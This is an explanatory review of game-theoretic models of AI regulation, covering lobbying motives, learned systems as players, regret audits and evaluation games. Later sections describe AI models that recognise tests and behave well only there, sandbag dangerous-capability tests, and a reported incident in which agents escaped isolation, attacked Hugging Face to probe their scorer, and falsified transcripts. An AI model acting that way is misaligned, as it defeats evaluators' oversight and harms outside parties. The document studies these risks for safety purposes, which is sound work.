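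Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is useful for spotting tactics, but many items are only attempts. A company that complains in public about unfair rules counts as an instance even if no official changes anything. Some items, such as bribery and retaliation against whistleblowers, are harmful in themselves.

To show that influence worked, researchers could compare drafts of a law from before and after officials met with companies, and check whether officials already had other reasons for the changes. Showing that the influence harmed the public is even harder. For the EU's delay, researchers would have to estimate the harm that the postponed duties would have prevented and compare it with the savings.

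### Why developers support regulation

Some developers ask for rules that they will have to follow. One expert who spoke to Wei and colleagues thought that some companies could fully support protecting public health and safety. Another, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because this costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. A company might also accept costly safeguards if its rivals have to accept them too. In the supply chain model, each side gained from minimum requirements that bound both.

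An invented example shows when these motives lead to different positions. As in the earlier example with two developers, each company pays its own compliance costs and gains customers worth half of its rival's compliance costs. The table shows what three rules are worth to a company that supports regulation for one of these reasons.

| Cost to the company | Cost to its rival | Wants only an advantage | Also gains 2 when both are bound | Also values the public's safety at 5 |
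|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +3 | +6 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| 4 | 1 | −3.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

All three companies would support the first rule, so their motives can't be inferred from that support. Their responses to the second rule identify the company that only wants an advantage. Only the company that cares about the public would support the third rule, which burdens the supporter most. The test is imperfect because a company that gained 4 from binding its rival would also support the third rule. One could then check whether that company adopts expensive safeguards when its rivals don't have to. But even a sincere company might refuse if it thought a less careful rival would take its customers.

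Opposition is also hard to interpret. A company that cares about safety may oppose a badly written rule, and one that doesn't may endorse a strict rule that it expects to fail. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

In the supply chain model, the general developer did better when a strict floor bound only the specialist than when floors bound both. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the industry might try to move requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that use them. Three experts said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. A profit-seeking developer in the model would take the same position, though a real developer may honestly believe that it is better policy.

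The explanation based on raising rivals' costs had less support in the interviews. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it mattered. One pointed out that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but this reason weakens as sales grow. The other thought regulation could add little to the barriers to entry when training a model can cost a billion dollars. That argument applies to newcomers, however, and a rule can still burden one large developer more than another.

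The most informative evidence would be how a developer's position changes when an amendment shifts costs towards it. If the developer stops backing a bill once lawmakers extend the duties to its own models, it is more likely that it wanted an advantage. Continued support, in private meetings as well as in public, would make it more likely that the developer was sincerely concerned or wanted a mutual commitment. The lobbying records that Tanglis and O'Grady used mostly show which topics a client lobbied on, so researchers would also need companies' letters to lawmakers, their proposed amendments and notes of their meetings.

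## When a learned system makes the developer's choices

A company's letters and proposed amendments are evidence of its aims because the people who wrote them also run the company. If an AI system makes some of the decisions, researchers also need to know what that system responds to, because it may react to a new requirement quite differently from a manager.

### Advice, delegation and research

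When a developer uses AI only as an adviser, managers still decide, so the company is still the player and the advice only affects what it knows. But competitors may get their advice from the same place. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, describe a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The department alleges that landlords use it to share confidential information and align their rents. Developers that asked the same AI system how strictly a regulator would enforce a rule might also act alike without communicating.

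A company can delegate decisions to a learned system, such as a pricing algorithm that may change prices all day without human approval. Managers choose the system and its goal, but its behaviour then depends on its training. A game-theoretic model of delegation therefore needs two layers, one for the company's choice of system and one for the system's own choices.

AI can also do much of the research while people set the priorities, which is closest to what the leading laboratories describe. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In a later post, it says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI (2026) says in *Research acceleration* that it has built an "automated research intern". It does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled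 researcher a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". The companies measured this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

None of these figures describes an AI system deciding whether to meet a requirement, but a research system can affect safety without making that decision. For example, if it skips a slow test because its training rewarded finishing quickly, the product is less safe even though no manager chose to save money on safety.

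### What a game assumes about its players

The models in the earlier sections rely on four assumptions about a player. Training puts something looser in place of each.

| What a game assumes | What a trained system has |
|---|---|
| Stable payoffs | Tendencies that scored well in training and may not carry over to new situations |
| Beliefs about the other side | Predictions from its training data and from any records it receives |
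| Best responses | Outputs drawn at random from a range of likely ones |
| Continuity over time | Memory only if someone supplies it, until the next version replaces the system |

A learned system's training may never have taken the developer's profit into account. A system trained to write working code, for example, won't necessarily respond to a fine on its developer. For the fine to affect the system's choices, someone at the developer has to build it into the system's training or instructions.

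Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can predict what another player will do from a record of past play, but they don't necessarily act on the prediction. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites experiments in which models' decisions did not fit the probabilities they had stated, and others in which their choices between risky options varied a lot with the prompt and the model.

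Continuity matters most in models of reputation. A company has a record of the fines it has paid, but a language model usually starts each task without a record of earlier ones unless someone provides it. Punishing one version of the model has no effect on the next unless the developer takes the punishment into account when making it.

The company can make up for much of this. If it is fined, it can rewrite the system's instructions, retrain the system or buy another one. Systems that earn more then replace those that earn less, much as strategies with higher payoffs spread in an evolutionary game. The company may end up close to a best response even though its system never calculated one, but this could take a long time.

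### A fine that takes 350 periods to work

Suppose an AI system decides in every period whether to follow a safety procedure. The developer gains 1 from a breach and pays a fine of 3 if the regulator detects it, which happens with probability *q*. A breach is therefore worth 1 − 3*q* on average. Compliance is worth 0, so it is the better choice when *q* exceeds 1/3.

For the first 100 periods *q* is 0.1, so each breach gains 0.7 on average. Then the regulator hires more inspectors and *q* rises to 0.4, so each breach loses 0.2 on average. A player that knows this and plays a best response complies at once.

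Now suppose a learner chooses whichever action has had the better average payoff over its whole past, and can work out what both actions would have yielded. After 100 periods, breaching is ahead by a total of 70. That lead then shrinks by only 0.2 per period, so the learner goes on breaching for another 350 periods before compliance looks better.

A regulator that reviewed its new policy after 100 or 200 periods would conclude that the fine doesn't work. It might then give up on a fine that was large enough. It would do better to enforce strictly at first. If the regulator caught every breach, each breach would lose 2 and the learner would switch after 35 periods, so the regulator would have to catch 35 breaches instead of about 140.

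A language model, however, can read the new rule. Kang reviews evidence that such models adapt to information in their prompts without changing their weights. If the developer tells the system that detection has risen to 0.4, and the system can work out what that means for its instructions, the delay could disappear. The example therefore fits systems that learn only from rewards, and language models whose training affects their behavior more than the prompt does.

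Firms run by people also learn slowly. A company may need several fines before it rewrites its procedures, so it is fairer to compare a learned system with real companies than with a perfect best responder. A learner could be faster if it gave more weight to recent experience. One that used only the last 50 periods would switch after 39.

How long 350 periods last depends on what the system decides. They would last 70 years for a developer that releases five models a year and makes one decision per model, but only a day or two for a coding system that makes hundreds of small choices a day.

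### What a leader can gain from a learner

Computer scientists measure a learner's performance by its regret:

regret = payoff of the best fixed choice in hindsight − payoff received

A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the compliance example, the slow learner gained 70 in the first 100 periods and lost 70 in the next 350. Always breaching or always complying would also have netted zero, so the learner's regret after 450 periods is zero, even though switching at the right moment would have earned it 70.

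Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get at least about as much per round against a no-regret learner as it would by committing to a rule against a player that best-responds. In the compliance example, if the regulator keeps detection slightly above 1/3, a no-regret learner will comply almost all the time in the long run.

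The learner responds to its own experience rather than to announcements, so a regulator with no credibility can still influence it by building up a record of inspections. But the regulator has to keep inspecting long enough for the learner to adapt, which may be hard for an administration that expects to lose office.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has only two actions, the leader cannot get more in the long run than it would by committing. Suppose the regulator, as leader, tries to save money by exploiting the learner's slowness. It starts with a new system and inspects 60% of the time for 100 periods. Breaching falls 0.8 behind complying per period, or 80 in total. The regulator then stops inspecting, and the learner goes on complying for 80 periods while breaching catches up. Over the 180 periods, the regulator has inspected a third of the time on average, exactly the rate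 at which steady inspection would have begun to work.

With three actions it sometimes can. The table is based on an example from Deng and colleagues, with the leader's payoff first. (They use a tiny number that depends on the learning algorithm where the table has 0.01.)

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
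| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader that commits to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom gets at most 0. To get more when the learner plays Right, it would have to play Bottom more than half the time, but the learner would then prefer Middle.

Over 1,000 rounds, the leader can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. The learner, which again chooses by past totals, plays Left during the first half. Within a few rounds of the switch, Left's total falls behind Right's. Middle would then be the best choice, but its total is −500 at the switch and doesn't catch up until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the leader gets 2 in each of those rounds, which averages to nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

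The learner still has almost no regret, because no single choice would have earned it more over the 1,000 rounds. But in the rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned it almost 500 more. Swap regret includes this loss, which ordinary regret misses, because swap regret compares each choice the learner made with the alternatives over only the rounds when it made that choice. A leader cannot get more than its commitment payoff against a learner with no swap regret.

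Conversely, a patient developer could lead a regulator that lets a learned system decide how strictly to test. In the invented case from the first section, the regulator has only two choices, so the developer could not do better this way than by moving first, but moving first already gave it its best outcome.

These guarantees are weaker when a regulator faces several developers. *Playing against no-regret players* studies games with one leader and two or more learners, and gives an example in which the leader gets less than its commitment payoff.

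According to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), a leader can still secure the payoff it would get if the learners could coordinate their responses to its rule.

A regulator may also have to experiment because it doesn't know in advance which rule works best. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best rule grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner goes by past averages, but much more slowly if the learner has no swap regret.

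### Auditing what a system has learned

If regret indicates how a learned system responds to incentives, a regulator might want to measure it. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose measuring it in pricing algorithms. In simulations, some of these algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement to find sellers liable for collusion, so the law doesn't easily apply to such cases.

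Hartline and colleagues propose that a regulator examine the prices and sales that a pricing algorithm records while in use. The code of a neural network gives little information about its behaviour, and test inputs may differ from the inputs it receives in the market. The regulator would use the records to calculate the algorithm's calibrated regret, which, like swap regret, measures how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one.

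In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and buyers value each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers could charge 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, the low-cost seller earns about 0.171 per buyer, but it could earn 0.177 by charging 0.52 while its rival stays at 0.66. If it keeps charging 0.60, it therefore builds up regret of 0.006 per buyer, which an auditor with enough data can detect. At the competitive prices, neither seller has any regret.

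The auditor has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The original proposal required the algorithm to try every price occasionally. The refined version by Hartline, Wang and Zhang drops this requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices, so a seller passes only if its regret would still be low. They also show why ordinary regret is too weak a test. In their example, both sellers have almost no ordinary regret, yet one manipulates the other into charging more than the competitive price for a substantial share of the rounds, and both profit.

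A seller can still pass the audit by acting as if its costs were higher. In the example with two sellers, 0.60 would be the best price for a seller with a cost of about 0.26, so an auditor who thought that cost plausible would find nothing wrong. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market.

The method doesn't transfer directly to safety. A seller that responds well to its incentives is competing, which is what a competition regulator wants. But when the probability of detection is only 0.1, a system with no regret breaches the safety procedure every time. A system that complied anyway would have a regret of 0.7 per period and fail the audit, even though the public would prefer that system. For a safety regulator, the audit could at best show whether a system responds to fines, and so whether raising fines is likely to help.

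### Equilibrium for players that learn

Two papers from 2026 try to make the theory work for learned players, one by changing the definition of equilibrium and the other by requiring less of the players.

D'Andrea and Light (2026) argue in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that we should not generally expect standard learning algorithms to find a Markov perfect equilibrium, because it is too hard to compute. They propose a weaker notion, the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium.

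Suppose a long learning process is recorded in full, with the state of the game and every player's behaviour at each moment. One moment is drawn at random, and a player is told the state but not how everyone was behaving. The record is an equilibrium of this kind if no player could expect to gain by switching to any fixed action at that moment, with everyone then continuing to behave as they did at the time.

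Algorithms approach such an equilibrium if they keep regret low in each state and correctly estimate their own future payoffs under everyone's current behaviour. D'Andrea and Light prove that two common kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) do this under mild conditions. For one of them, the upper limit on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of completed episodes, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes.

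The drawback is that the new notion gives vaguer predictions. In one example, two players can each pay 0.5 to improve the chance of reaching a state that benefits both, like two developers deciding whether to fund shared safety work. Markov perfect equilibrium allows only three possibilities in the bad state: one player invests, the other does, or each invests half of the time. The new notion allows a range of behaviour, including each player investing only a third of the time. Another drawback is that the proofs cover algorithms that store separate values for each state, which language models do not do.

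Kang keeps the Nash equilibrium but doesn't require agents to choose exact best responses. The agents start with several hypotheses about how the others play and update the probability of each as they watch. They then draw one hypothesis at random and respond to it. In an endlessly repeated game, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they learn their own payoffs only from noisy experience.

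The proof needs some strong assumptions. Each agent must give some weight from the start to how the others really behave, which is hard to satisfy when a regulator may revise its requirements for reasons nobody foresaw. Everyone must also see all past actions, but the regulator in the compliance example misses 60% of breaches even after hiring more inspectors. Being close to some Nash equilibrium is also only mildly reassuring, because the invented case in the first section had one equilibrium with High safety spending and another with Low.

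Agents that predict only the next move can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but they generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the threat of a renewed race sustains pacing, and a short-sighted AI system would ignore that threat.

Kang tested the theory by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play five repeated games against copies of itself, and reports that the results fit the predictions. The agents that did well had instructions to form hypotheses and plan ahead, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would do this without being told to.

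### Language models as regulator, developer and user

Other researchers have given language models a payoff table and asked them to play. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, used the game of Alalawi and colleagues with the same payoffs, in which unsafe AI either lowered the user's payoff by 0.4 or raised it by 0.8. AI agents played the regulator, the developer and the user, one in each role. All three agents in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and they could not communicate.

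The table compares the most common results of single-round games with those of the original evolutionary model. In some games, users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation.

| | No reputation to go by | Reputation known, regulation costs 0.5 | Reputation known, regulation costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | Users adopt, developers are unsafe, regulators are careless | Users adopt, developers are safe, regulators are careful | Users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are careless |
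| GPT-4o | Users mostly refuse, developers vary, regulators are often careful | As in the evolutionary model | More trust and compliance than in the evolutionary model |
| Mistral Large | Users mostly adopt, developers are safe, regulators are careful | Users refuse, developers are unsafe, regulators are careless | As in the evolutionary model |

The answer to the main policy question differed between the two language models. Letting users see the regulator's reputation increased trust with GPT-4o but destroyed it with Mistral Large. Testing only one model would have led to a confident and possibly wrong conclusion.

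Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's choices moved closer to the theory's predictions. The developers and regulators it played started out cooperative and became less so, while the users it played showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered.

Buscemi and colleagues also gave one agent at a time a personality, such as "risk-taking" for the user or "strict" for the regulator, by adding a few words to the prompt. They did this in the setting where reputation was known, regulation was cheap and unsafe AI was harmful. In most cases users refused, developers were unsafe and regulators were careless. This happened even with GPT-4o, which had favoured trust and compliance without the added words.

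Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models may have picked up real-world distrust of AI companies and regulators from their training data. The experiment does not distinguish this from simpler explanations, such as poor arithmetic or sensitivity to wording.

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) added the media as a fourth player, which can pay to investigate either developers or regulators. They used the same two language models in single-round games. The media agents investigated when the benefit to their reputation was high enough. When they investigated developers, the developers mostly worked safely and the regulators were careless, as the evolutionary theory predicted. When they investigated regulators, the regulators were still mostly careless, which the theory had not predicted.

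### What role-play can show

Balabanova and colleagues print the prompt they gave the agents. It describes the four roles in a few sentences, lists the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and tells the model to maximise its rewards and output only its choice. It labels the choices Option A and Option B so that loaded words like "trust" don't influence the answer.

In the printed example, the regulator's payoff is at least 2.8 higher from Option B than from Option A, whatever the other players do. A model that compares the payoffs will choose B, which represents careless regulation. The prompt doesn't specify which behaviour each letter stands for. It even describes the lenient regulator first, although the payoffs imply that Option A is the strict choice. A "careless" answer is therefore weak evidence of the model's attitude to regulation.

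Such experiments can show whether a model finds the better option in a table, how much its choices vary with the wording, and whether two models behave alike. This is useful to know before a company delegates a decision to a model. The experiments can also suggest possibilities for researchers to examine with better methods.

Experiments in which GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the developer can't show how a real developer would behave, or how an AI system working inside one would behave. The payoffs are only numbers in a text, so a bad choice has no consequences for the model, and playing doesn't change its weights. A system that a developer had trained for months to finish research quickly might behave very differently from a general chatbot told to play "developer". Models newer than these two, which date from 2024, are probably better at comparing payoffs. That would bring their answers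 closer to the theory but wouldn't make those answers better evidence about companies.

Buscemi and colleagues kept the payoffs constant over the ten rounds. A more informative experiment would raise the detection rate halfway through, announce the change to only some agents, and count the rounds until each group complied. That would test directly whether language models avoid the long delay in the compliance example.

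### A simulated market for AI evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in a more limited role. Its simulation has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, four types of funder, the media and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models plan for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules determine test scores, accidents and customer behavior.

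They used it to ask whether an evaluator should keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train for them. They measured the gap between a model's published score and how satisfied its customers were. In ten runs per condition with Claude Sonnet 4.6, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three, which were for following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

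Scores can rise on a secret test because it may measure a slightly different mix of skills from the public one. Suppose a public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, and an AI model scores 0.4 on knowledge and 0.6 on reasoning. Its overall score is 0.47. If the secret version weights the two equally, the score rises to 0.50, even though the model is no better at medicine. In the simulation, developers had put more effort into reasoning because the tests as a whole rewarded it, so a shift in weight towards reasoning raised their scores.

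The language models contributed little to this finding. Dave and colleagues also ran the simulation 50 times per condition with simple planning rules instead of language models, and secrecy moved the gap in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests. This makes the finding more credible, because it doesn't depend on one model's quirks. It still depends on numbers the researchers chose by hand, including the skills each test measures and what customers need. They call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" and say it doesn't predict any real market. The simulation leaves out regulators that can block a product before release, so it can't show how secret questions would work in a mandatory evaluation.

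### A new model that changes the rules without being used

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, study a market in which two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain, negotiate or persuade on their behalf. A regulator sets the market's rules, such as what information the parties have and how many rounds they may talk, to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. The payoffs come from 80,100 games among 13 language models, recorded by an earlier project for other purposes.

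In one of their examples, four models are available. The regulator picks the fairest rules, under which Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which nobody uses the new model and fairness is 0.990. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gains from releasing the model, even though nobody uses it, because its availability changed the rules.

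Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. They compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 possible releases. In many cases one party gained and the other lost, and the effect accounted for up to about 30% of these. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best.

Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. When the regulator aimed for fairness, the effect's share of the cases with one winner and one loser rose from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining and from 12.8% to 23.3% in negotiation. A release can then change both the rules and which model the regulator bans, so it has more ways to shift the outcome. The effect declined once the regulator could ban enough models.

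In this study, the language models only supply the payoffs. Shapira and colleagues calculate the rest as an ordinary game in which Alice, Bob and the regulator all know how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules. A real regulator would rarely know that much, and might not react to a model that nobody was using. The researchers also added models one at a time to see what would happen, so the releases in the data were not strategic. The study shows that a developer could profit from such a release under these conditions, but not that any developer has tried.

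## When the model under test responds to the test

The new model in Shapira and colleagues' market changed the rules without anyone using it. A model under evaluation can influence the regulator more directly, through its behaviour in the test. In the invented case of the full test and the light check, a model with Low safety spending always failed the full test. That assumption doesn't hold if a model behaves well when it appears to be in a test and badly when it appears to be in real use.

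Some cases of this kind need only two players. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. The company's engineers wrote the software, so the game was between the regulator and the company. The same behaviour can also appear without anyone planning it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who bred digital organisms and tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except the tests.

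If a developer's training produces something similar, the developer may be as surprised as the regulator. The game then needs a third player, the model. Kovařík and colleagues require only that this player behave as if it were choosing strategically.

### The evaluation game

Kovařík and colleagues describe a game between an evaluator, here the regulator, and an AI that may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims the evaluator does not share.

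1. The regulator tests one copy of the AI, which either complies or defects.
2. The regulator sees the result and decides whether to allow deployment.
3. If it does, a second copy acts in the real world and again complies or defects.

If the AI is not deployed, both players get 0. If it is deployed, a misaligned AI gets 1 if it takes the action it prefers. The regulator gets 1 if the deployed copy complies and −1 if it defects. The developer has no move, though a fuller model could add an earlier stage where the developer chooses how to train the AI.

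A player has imperfect recall if it can forget something it once knew. This game uses imperfect recall to model an AI that cannot tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. The deployed copy does not remember that the AI has already passed a test, so the AI must follow the same plan in both situations.

According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), testing is effective only if the AI cannot tell a simulated environment from the real one and forgets whether it has acted in a simulation before. Language models usually have no memory of earlier tasks, so the harder part is making a test look like real use.

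### An illustration with nine tests

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in every situation, and the regulator allows deployment only if it behaves in all of *n* tests. The chance that it passes and then misbehaves in deployment is

*p*(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model with a high *p* will probably fail a test, and one with a low *p* will probably behave in deployment too. With one test, the chance that a model passes and then misbehaves in deployment is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it is 0.25. With nine tests, the chance that it passes them all and then misbehaves is highest at *p* = 1/10, where it is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. The regulator doesn't need to know *p* to use these figures as upper limits.

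If the model can tell tests from deployment, it can behave well in every test and misbehave afterwards. A model that does this passes every test with probability 1, however many tests there are, so the bound no longer holds.

The bound also assumes that the model pursues a single goal, so that the same *p* applies everywhere. If the model behaves differently when it gives legal advice, nine coding tests are weak evidence of what it will do there. The draws must also be independent. If the nine tests are near-copies and the model does the same thing in all of them, they count as one test and the bound is 0.25 again. The calculation covers one deployment with one action. Over 10,000 uses, the expected number of misbehaviours could reach 387 unless the regulator withdraws the model after the first few.

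Kovařík and colleagues work through a larger case, in which a coding assistant faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. A misaligned version that gains only from writing insecure code in deployment does best if its chance of doing so on each test or task, *p*, is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times in deployment.

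The result also depends on what the model gains from behaving well in deployment. Suppose there are nine tests and misbehaving in deployment is worth 1 to the model. If behaving well is worth more than 0.1, the model never misbehaves, because it has too much to lose by failing a test. If behaving well is worth −1, the model misbehaves 55% of the time and almost always fails at least one test. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call the first effect disciplining and the second screening. They show that if the tester commits to a testing procedure, it can make either effect as strong as it likes by adding tests. A tester that cannot commit can still screen, but testing then helps only if the model has imperfect recall.

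### When the model can sometimes tell

Kovařík and colleagues also consider a model that sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test or in deployment, and otherwise sees nothing informative. The table applies this to the illustration, for a model that gains only from misbehaving in deployment.

| What the model can recognise | Its best plan | Chance of passing nine tests | Chance of passing and then misbehaving |
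|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Misbehave 10% of the time | 39% | 3.9% |
| 90% of tests | Misbehave unless it sees a sign of a test | 39% | 39% |
| 20% of deployed situations | Misbehave only when it sees a sign of deployment | 100% | 20% |
| Everything | Misbehave whenever it is in deployment | 100% | 100% |

When the model recognises most tests, more tests still help, but the regulator needs about 95 to get back to 3.9%. When it recognises some deployed situations, more tests don't help, because the model behaves in every test and waits to misbehave until it is certain it has been deployed. Extra tests make waiting more attractive. With nine tests, waiting is the best plan if the model can recognise at least 10% of deployed situations, and with 99 tests that threshold falls to 1%.

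Realistic tests can't solve the problem alone, because no test can imitate everything that happens in real use. Kovařík and colleagues mention the alternative of limiting deployment to situations that resemble the tests. A regulator could approve a model only for the tasks it was tested on, but this would rule out its other uses.

### What a fine cannot bring out

In the models by Callander and Li and by Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer has information that the regulator wants. A large enough penalty can make the developer reveal it. For example, if a release earns the developer 4, a fine above 4 for an unreported danger is enough.

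Suppose a developer's own tests found nothing, so it has nothing to report, but it sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and behaves well only in tests. With a fine of 10, it expects to earn 4 − 2 = 2, so it releases the model. With a fine above 20, it does not release the model, although there is an 80% chance that the model is safe. The regulator does not learn from either fine whether the model is dangerous.

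The fine gives the developer a reason to find out whether its model is dangerous. At a fine of 10, a test that always revealed the truth would raise the developer's expected earnings from 2 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. It would therefore pay up to 1.2 for such a test, but nothing for one that a dangerous model recognises and passes. Penalties can encourage developers to look for better tests, but cannot guarantee that anyone will find one.

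In *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI knows the true probabilities that matter for a decision, while its human designer knows neither those probabilities nor whether the AI wants to help or do harm. A harmful AI may lie, but only within the range the designer finds plausible. The paper examines how much information and discretion to give the AI so that even a harmful one can do only limited damage, rather than how to detect a harmful one.

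### Detecting a danger that grows

Even when a model does nothing to influence its tests, they can miss a danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how late a regulator is likely to notice that AI models have crossed a danger threshold. They measure danger on a single scale and give the tests a sensitivity *r* at each level of danger. The regulator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the threshold is *y*\* and the true level is *y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

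e^(−*A*), where *A* is the total of *r* between *y*\* and *y*

Suppose the threshold is 5, the true level has reached 10, and *r* is 0.5 throughout. Then *A* is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If the evaluators have few tests for the most serious dangers and *r* falls to 0.1 above level 6, *A* is 0.9 and the chance of a miss is 41%. Bova and colleagues conclude that regulators should divide their resources between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Competition makes this harder, because developers in a hurry leave less time to build tests for the more severe dangers.

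In these calculations, *r* depends on the tests, not on any choice by the model. Bova and colleagues list deliberate underperformance as a barrier to testing but do not model it. A model that recognised the severe tests and failed them on purpose would reduce *r* to zero above the threshold. The regulator would then miss every crossing, even though its estimates of lesser dangers had always been accurate.

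This problem affects only reassuring results. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, a test can still show the minimum a model can do. If a model carries out a dangerous task in a test, it is capable of that task, whether or not it recognised the test.

### How well current models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models which records of conversations and tasks came from evaluations. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

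These scores rule out the assumption that test and deployment look identical, but they don't establish which row of the table applies. A score of 0.75 could come from a model that recognizes half of the real situations with certainty and guesses about everything else, or from one that has weak evidence about every case. Only the first model could wait for a sure sign of deployment.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their real-use records came from public sources and may differ from a developer's actual traffic. Differences in which AI had produced those records accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

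Other evidence suggests that recognition does affect behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports more covert misbehaviour when researchers suppressed a model's test awareness and less when they added it. A model that recognises a test would therefore look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model referred so often to being tested.

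### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as intended.

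This case doesn't fit the evaluation game well. The AI's payoff in that game depends only on whether it is deployed, so it has a reason to behave well in tests. These agents misbehaved during a test, apparently to get a better score. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. A regulator that predicted their behavior from the actual scoring rule would have been wrong.

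Misbehaviour during a test is easier to catch if the record is reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In the nine-test illustration, if half the misbehaviour during tests left no trace, the bound would double from 0.039 to 0.077.

METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR says these agents are often unreliable. The evidence also covers only a single incident, so it can't show how common such conduct is.

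The incident shows what a regulator might ask for when the developer doesn't know why its model misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the conduct and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, so the regulator would have to decide whether the model could stay in use in the meantime.

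Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but that reasoning may be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that some of its models reasoned so elaborately about how they would be scored that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in a test. A model may also recognise a safety test but misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it may conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the right answer is to refuse a dangerous one.

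### Habit or strategy

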